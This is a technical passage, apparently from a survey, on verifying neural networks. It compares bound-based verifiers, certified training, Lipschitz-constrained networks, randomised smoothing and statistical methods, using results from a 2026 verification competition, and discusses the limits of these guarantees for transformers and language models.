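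Rounding outward keeps the bounds valid, but the gap between them can then close only to within the rounding error. For the tent function, the certified maximum might end at 0.5000001 instead of 0.5. A verifier that ignores rounding may report that its bounds have met exactly, but it has not proved this for the program that someone will run. The rounding error hardly matters for a tolerance of 0.01, but it does matter for properties that hold by a very thin margin, which are also the ones that need the most splits.

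### Transformers

Most current language models and some image classifiers are transformers. A transformer represents its input as a list of vectors, one for each word fragment (token) or patch of an image. Its attention layers compare these vectors in pairs by multiplying their entries and adding up the products. A function called softmax then turns these sums into positive weights that add up to 1.

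*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) identifies the products and the softmax as the reasons transformers are harder to verify than older networks. The products are a problem because both factors depend on the input. Suppose q and k each lie between -1 and 1. The product qk is 1 at both (1, 1) and (-1, -1). Any convex region that contains both points also contains their midpoint, so it allows the product to be 1 at q = k = 0, where it is actually 0.

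Splitting is less effective here than for ReLUs because, as with the sigmoid, no finite number of cuts eliminates the error. In GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, each attention score is the sum of 64 such products, and their errors can add up before they reach the softmax.

The vision transformers in the competition are tiny, with two or three layers of three attention heads each. They classify small colour photographs with about 60% accuracy. They replace the usual layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by an amount that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed amounts once training ends. All 3,072 input values may change by up to 1/255, one step of brightness.

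On these networks, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. The CIFAR-100 residual networks have roughly 40 times as many parameters, but α,β-CROWN left a smaller share of their problems undecided. The comparison is rough because the teams filtered the two sets of problems differently, but the result fits the argument about products.

ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties and took first place on this set, but there are reasons to be cautious about this result. ACT finished tenth overall, decided under a quarter of the CIFAR-100 problems and gave ten wrong answers on other sets. The filtering also left other tools almost no chance of finding a counterexample that would expose a false proof here, and the α,β-CROWN team warns that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but its result on this set isn't enough to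 confirm that.

### Language models

The competition has no large language model. The closest is the safeNLP set, where verifiers try to prove that a classifier still recognises a question, such as whether the user is talking to a robot, after someone rewords it. A language model first turns each sentence into a vector, but the verifiers examine only the small classifier, whose input is 30 numbers from that vector.

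Some researchers have tried to verify the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports tests on BERT-tiny, a text classifier with 4.4 million parameters, and on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For GPT-2, the aim is to show that the predicted next token still has the highest score among all 50,257 tokens when the numbers that represent the text change slightly.

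These results are weaker than proofs because the method estimates how far the outputs can move, then enlarges the estimate by a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, some certificates were wrong. With 2, there were no known errors in 450 checks on 150 texts, but the share of texts certified for changes of up to 0.002 fell from 54% to 40%. A multiplier chosen because it worked on a sample can still fail on other texts. Even if the 150 texts were a random sample, finding no errors in them would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 2%.

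Other work keeps soundness but gives up completeness. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the verifier CORA to language models, and *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses the same kind of enclosure to prove fairness. Both represent a set of values as a zonotope, a symmetric shape defined by a centre and a list of directions, each scaled by a number between -1 and 1. The verifier passes this shape through the network and enlarges it at every non-linear step. Like other enclosures, the final shape can prove a property but not refute it. Ladner and colleagues also cite ZonoGPT, an enclosure for large GPT models proposed by NeuralSAT's developers.

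Complete methods do not yet handle ordinary language models. According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), the existing exact encoding for transformers works only if sparsemax replaces softmax, and nobody has yet shown that exact set-based methods can handle softmax attention at scale. Like softmax, sparsemax produces weights that add up to 1, but it can set small ones to exactly zero. For scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, while sparsemax gives 1 and 0. Sparsemax is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network, so a solver can split it into linear cases.

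*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) alters models in the GPT-2 family to suit the solver by removing their normalisation layers and replacing softmax with sparsemax. A proof about the altered model does not apply to the original, so this approach is most useful to developers willing to deploy the altered version.

Even GPT-2 is small by current standards. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, about 3,300 times as many as this version of GPT-2. Some later open-weight models are larger.

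The difference in neurons is smaller but still large. GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with 3,072 feed-forward neurons (those outside attention), or 36,864 per token. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 53,248 each, or about 6.7 million per token. Premise 2 of the survey's argument, that state-of-the-art networks have at least several million hidden neurons, therefore holds for this model even when it processes a single token. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a verifier would have to bound every attention score and about 6.7 billion feed-forward neurons, roughly 500 times as many neurons as VGG-16 has in total.

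Llama's weights alone take up 810 GB at two bytes each, which is more than 33 of the competition's GPUs can hold. Dividing the work among many GPUs, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin do, could provide enough memory. But the verifier would still have to propagate bounds through 126 attention layers, and α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 properties undecided on transformers with two or three such layers.

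## Whether one-sided or statistical guarantees are enough

Converging bounds take a lot of computation, so a user may reasonably ask for a method that takes less. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an answer with some error tolerance "may suffice in many practical scenarios". One-sided bounds can take as little as one pass through the network, and statistical methods need only enough runs to support a probabilistic guarantee.

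One-sided bounds are inconclusive when a proof fails. If max(x_1, x_2) must stay below 1.2, the triangle relaxation's upper bound of 1.5 doesn't show whether the network is unsafe or the bound is loose. The size of the shortfall doesn't show this either, because the error of a convex relaxation can be arbitrarily large, as Mao and colleagues proved. A network with a certified bound of 500 may be safer than one with a certified bound of 1.5. Running an attack as well resolves the question only if the attack succeeds.

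### A verifier that never splits

SuperSimple, a tool that Konstantin Kaulen entered in the 2026 competition, gives an idea of how often the bound is at fault. It first runs a PGD attack. If the attack finds no counterexample, SuperSimple computes bounds with CROWN and then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if these don't prove the property. It never splits a neuron or an input. Kaulen wrote it partly to find out how many of the competition's problems need a more elaborate method.

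Ladner and colleagues credit SuperSimple with 1,551 decided problems, compared with 3,164 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. But they list no results for SuperSimple on eight of the 24 problem sets. The other 16 sets contain 2,815 problems and allow a fairer comparison:

| Tool | Proven | Refuted | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,607 | 1,087 | 2,694 |

SuperSimple found 93% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only a third as many proofs. A plain attack therefore finds most of the counterexamples, and the more elaborate methods mainly add proofs. Of the 1,143 extra problems that α,β-CROWN decided, it proved the property in 1,063. So when SuperSimple returned "unknown" on a problem that α,β-CROWN could decide, the property was usually true and SuperSimple's bound was too loose to prove it.

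The comparison is unfair to SuperSimple in two ways. SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU, so it may sometimes have run out of time. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets also leave out every image that plain CROWN can verify, and SuperSimple proved nothing on either. Without those two sets, it has 41% as many proofs as α,β-CROWN instead of 34%. But Ladner and colleagues omit a tool from a set's results if it timed out on every problem, so SuperSimple may have tried some of the eight missing sets and decided nothing. SuperSimple also gave 14 wrong answers, all on a set of artificial logic problems.

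One-sided bounds and an attack are enough on some networks. SuperSimple decided 149 of 150 problems about malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN decided all 150. But on the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks, SuperSimple proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

### Training networks to be easy to bound

A developer who controls the training can change the network to suit the bounds. Training normally reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training images. Certified training also passes a box around each image through the network with interval propagation and computes the loss for the worst scores that the intervals allow. In the method that Gowal and colleagues introduced, training reduces

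κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 - κ) × (worst-case loss from intervals),

where κ falls from 1 to 0 as training proceeds. Two newer methods rely less on the full box. SABR uses a smaller box around an adversarial example, and MTL-IBP mixes the worst-case loss with the loss on attacked images. The best current methods all use intervals, even though intervals are among the loosest bounds, according to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*.

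Certified training makes networks much less accurate on unchanged images. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. In this table, ε is the largest change allowed to each input value:

| Images and ε | Network | Correct without changes | Proven robust | Timed out | True robust share |
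|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81% to 30.17% |
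| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35% to 32.36% |

The last column follows from the two before it. The lower end of each range is the value if the network is robust on none of the undecided images, and the upper end is the value if it is robust on all of them.

These ranges show why loose bounds are a poor way to rank networks. The share of images proven robust is almost six percentage points higher for the standard CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 than for the wide one. But the wide network could still be the more robust of the two, because α,β-CROWN left more than twice as many images undecided on it. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs. These results come from branch and bound, and one-sided bounds alone would leave even wider ranges.

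Certified training doesn't always make verification fast, either. Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 properties were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each, a total of nearly 35 days of computing. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tries intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN first and uses branch and bound only on the images that remain. Even so, for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training took about seven hours and certification took more than 70.

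Kaulen and colleagues give the best reason to think that so much verification is unnecessary. They compare training methods by the combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy that each can reach. When they cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100, the comparison came out the same, and the verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208. They used only one-sided bounds while searching for good training settings, then ran branch and bound on the most promising networks. They argue that researchers should train networks that are quick to verify instead of raising time limits to prove a few more properties.

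That is a sensible way to choose a training method, but it is weaker evidence about how robust any network is, because a property still undecided after 1,000 seconds was also undecided after 100. Both time limits could therefore give the same wrong order.

More time might not help much. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that α,β-CROWN solved the vast majority of its problems in the 2025 competition within five minutes and few after that. But many competition problems have time limits shorter than five minutes, which would produce a plateau even if more time helped.

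The competition also included 60 problems from Kaulen's six networks. α,β-CROWN proved 27 and refuted 11, while SuperSimple refuted 11 and proved none. Kaulen chose these problems to be hard, and 18 had already timed out in his own tests, so SuperSimple would probably do better on ordinary images. But 12 of the 60 had taken α,β-CROWN less than ten seconds each, so some were only slightly beyond what SuperSimple could do.

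### Networks with a small Lipschitz constant

Another option is to build the network so that its Lipschitz constant is small from the start. The usual estimate multiplies the constants of the layers, which for the tent function gives 3 instead of the true value of 1. The error comes from the way the ReLU network computes the function. With an absolute value in place of the ReLU, the same function is

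f(x) = 0.5 - |x - 0.5|.

Each step in this formula has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product is 1, which is exact.

Designers of Lipschitz-constrained networks restrict each weight matrix so that it can't stretch its input, for example by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths. They combine these with activation functions whose Lipschitz constant is also 1, so the product of the layers' constants stays at 1 however many layers the network has.

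The label's lead then gives a safe distance, as it does in DeepGame. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, state the rule for a network with Lipschitz constant L. If the highest score leads the next by m, no change with a Euclidean length below

m / (√2 L)

can alter the label. The √2 allows for the worst case, in which the highest score falls while its rival rises by the same amount. If L = 1 and the two scores are 5 and 3, the safe distance is 2/√2, or about 1.41. The computation takes one run of the network, with no intervals, unstable neurons or search.

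This method works on very large networks. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained *LipNeXt* networks on ImageNet with one to two billion parameters, about 7 to 14 times as many as VGG-16. At a radius of 1, the networks' certified accuracy was up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz-constrained models. LipNeXt avoids convolutions, keeps its weight matrices orthogonal and uses an activation function based on the absolute value.

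ImageNet classifiers often take 150,528 numbers as input, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. At a radius of 1, a change spread evenly over all of them can move each by only about 0.0026, or two-thirds of one step of brightness. The same guarantee also covers concentrated changes, such as one value going from 0 to 1.

The main drawback is that someone has to design and train the network this way, so the method can't certify an existing network unless its Lipschitz constant happens to be small. *LiST* (2026) points out that the constraint also limits what a network can learn and often prevents it from producing the large leads that certification needs. Brau and colleagues exclude attention layers from their statement that standard layers are Lipschitz continuous, so the method does not directly apply to ordinary transformers.

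The certificate is also one-sided. If the formula gives 0.2, the nearest image with a different label may be 0.2 or 2 away. But Brau and colleagues describe a kind of classifier for which the certificate is exact. For two labels, the classifier's score equals the distance to the boundary between them, positive on one side and negative on the other.

For example, suppose the tent function f gives the label A when f(x) > 0.2 and B otherwise, and take f(x) - 0.2 as the score. At x = 0.4, the score is 0.2, and the label changes at x = 0.2, which is 0.2 away. At x = 0.1, the score is -0.1, and the boundary is 0.1 away. The size of the score equals the distance to the boundary in both cases because the slope is always 1 or -1, so the score never grows more slowly than the distance. Such a network has no gap between bounds to close, so running a verifier would add no information.

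### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify predictions without any restriction on the network's design. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on every noisy copy and returns the most common label. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability that the network gives this label to a noisy copy, the label is safe from any change with a Euclidean length below

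σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed value stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99 this number is 2.33, so noise with σ = 0.25 gives a safe distance of about 0.58.

Smoothing certifies a new classifier made from the original network and added noise, and the original may not be robust at all. Suppose a classifier of single numbers outputs A everywhere except in an interval 0.001 wide centered on x = 0.3, where it outputs B. With σ = 0.1, a noisy copy of x = 0.3 falls in that interval only about 0.4% of the time. The smoothed classifier therefore labels x = 0.3 as A and keeps that label for any shift smaller than about 0.27. The original classifier labels the same input B, and moving it by 0.001 changes the label. A company has to deploy the smoothed classifier to benefit from the guarantee.

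The probability in the guarantee comes from sampling. Nobody can compute p exactly, so the certifier runs the network on, say, 100,000 noisy copies of the image and calculates a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample made the bound too high. If the bound is correct, no change within the radius can alter the label. Someone who certifies 10,000 images at this confidence should expect at most about ten false certificates.

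Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Doubling the radius with the same noise would take about 500 trillion copies. Stronger noise can increase the radius without more copies, but it makes images harder for the network to recognise.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for changes with a Euclidean length below 0.5. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still counts smoothing as one of the two leading approaches for Euclidean distance, along with Lipschitz-constrained networks.

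The result is harder to compare with results from verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which usually limit the change to each input value separately. A box of half-width ε around an image with n values fits inside a Euclidean ball of radius ε√n. For an image with 150,528 values, a radius of 0.5 covers a box with a half-width of only 0.0013, or a third of one brightness step.

Smoothing also slows down deployment, because a smoothed classifier needs many runs for every prediction, whereas a verifier runs beforehand. In tests on image segmentation, where the network labels each pixel, *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found that smoothing matched a Lipschitz-constrained network only when it took about 600 times as long per image.

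### Conformal verification

Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and its successor n2v, offer a different kind of statistical guarantee, based on conformal prediction. NNV's developers say, in a description included by Ladner and colleagues, that the method can handle larger networks and inputs than their reachability methods can.

In its simplest form, the method draws random inputs from the region, runs the network on them and records the lowest output. Suppose it draws 999 inputs. If someone then draws one more in the same way, each of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely to give the lowest output, so the chance that the new input gives an output below the previous minimum is at most 1 in 1,000. This bound holds for any network of any size.

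The probability is over random inputs, both the 999 and the new one. This claim is much weaker than the one from smoothing, which covers every change within the radius. The earlier tent function with a narrow spike has a true minimum of -0.7. If 999 random inputs all miss the spike, which has a 37% chance of happening, the method returns a minimum close to 0. Its claim about random inputs is still correct, because only about one input in 1,000 lands in the spike.

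An attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Brau and colleagues observe that harmful changes are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. A conformal guarantee can therefore be true but useless against an attack. It is better suited to random disturbances such as sensor noise, as long as the noise in the test inputs follows the same distribution as the real noise.

The competition does not separate proofs from probabilistic guarantees, so a probabilistic "holds" would earn the same ten points as a proof. NNV reported 1,028 properties as true, and its developers do not say how many of these results, if any, rely on the conformal method.

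### CLEVER and the estimated Lipschitz constant

Huang and colleagues also class CLEVER as a statistical method. Many of the researchers behind Fast-Lin and CROWN developed it. CLEVER estimates a Lipschitz constant with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in random samples. It draws batches of random points near an image, computes how steeply the label's lead changes at each point and records the steepest slope in each batch. It then fits a probability distribution to these maxima and takes the distribution's upper end as the Lipschitz constant. Dividing the lead by this constant gives an estimate of the safe distance.

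CLEVER needs only slopes, which any training software can compute, so its developers could apply it to large ImageNet classifiers in 2018. But it estimates a lower bound without proving one. It samples points at random, as DeepGO's successors do when they estimate K, and the distribution it fits does not limit the chance that the estimated constant is too small.

That same year, Ian Goodfellow objected that CLEVER can greatly overestimate robustness when the slopes it samples don't reflect how much the output can change. For example, if a network first rounds each input value to the nearest of a few levels, its output is constant except at the jumps between levels, so the slope is 0 at almost every point that CLEVER samples. The estimated constant is then close to 0 and the estimated safe distance is very large, even though a tiny change that crosses a jump may alter the label.

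CLEVER's developers replied with a version that ignores the rounding step when it computes slopes. They could also point out that a function with real jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so it falls outside CLEVER's theory. These responses address rounding that the tester knows about, but not the spiked tent function, an ordinary ReLU network that can mislead CLEVER, just as it can mislead DeepGO, if every sampled point misses the spike.

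CLEVER can still be useful for comparing networks that nobody has designed to distort its scores. But for a user who wants a guarantee, it is less useful than smoothing, which limits the chance of error, or CROWN, which gives a proof.

### Whether the property is the right one

Any guarantee covers only the property that someone specified. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness makes a prediction stable without making it correct. If a network confidently classifies a 4 as a 9, a perfect verifier will prove that it still outputs 9 for every input in the box.

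Each proof also covers only one test image, while a deployed network sees new ones. Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as a probability over all possible images, which researchers can only estimate from a test set. With 10,000 test images, 66% of them proven robust, the sampling error is about one percentage point either way at 95% confidence. So even if the upper and lower bounds meet on every test image, any claim about a new image is still statistical, and it holds only if that image comes from the same source as the test set.

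Some of the competition's problems are closer to what a user might care about. In one set, a second network slants handwritten digits by varying amounts, and the verifier must show that the classifier still recognises them. Six tools decided all 72 of these problems. The proofs cover only the slanted digits that the second network produces, so their relevance to real handwriting depends on how realistic those digits are.

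The safeNLP problems have a similar weakness. Each input region is the smallest box that contains the vectors of all rewordings of one sentence. α,β-CROWN refuted 662 of the 1,080 properties, but most points in such a box probably match no sentence, so a counterexample may be something that no user could type. Also, a rewording that the developers didn't think of may fall outside the box.

The inputs in the MetaRoom set are views from a camera moving through a room. α,β-CROWN decided 99 of the 100 problems, but the camera movements are tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera would move much further in normal use.

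The cersyve set goes furthest beyond small boxes around single examples, because its input region covers the whole range of states. Each problem is to determine whether a control system that starts in a safe state will always stay safe. α,β-CROWN decided all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six. These systems have only two to six inputs, and engineers can define the unsafe states numerically, which nobody can do for the contents of a photograph.
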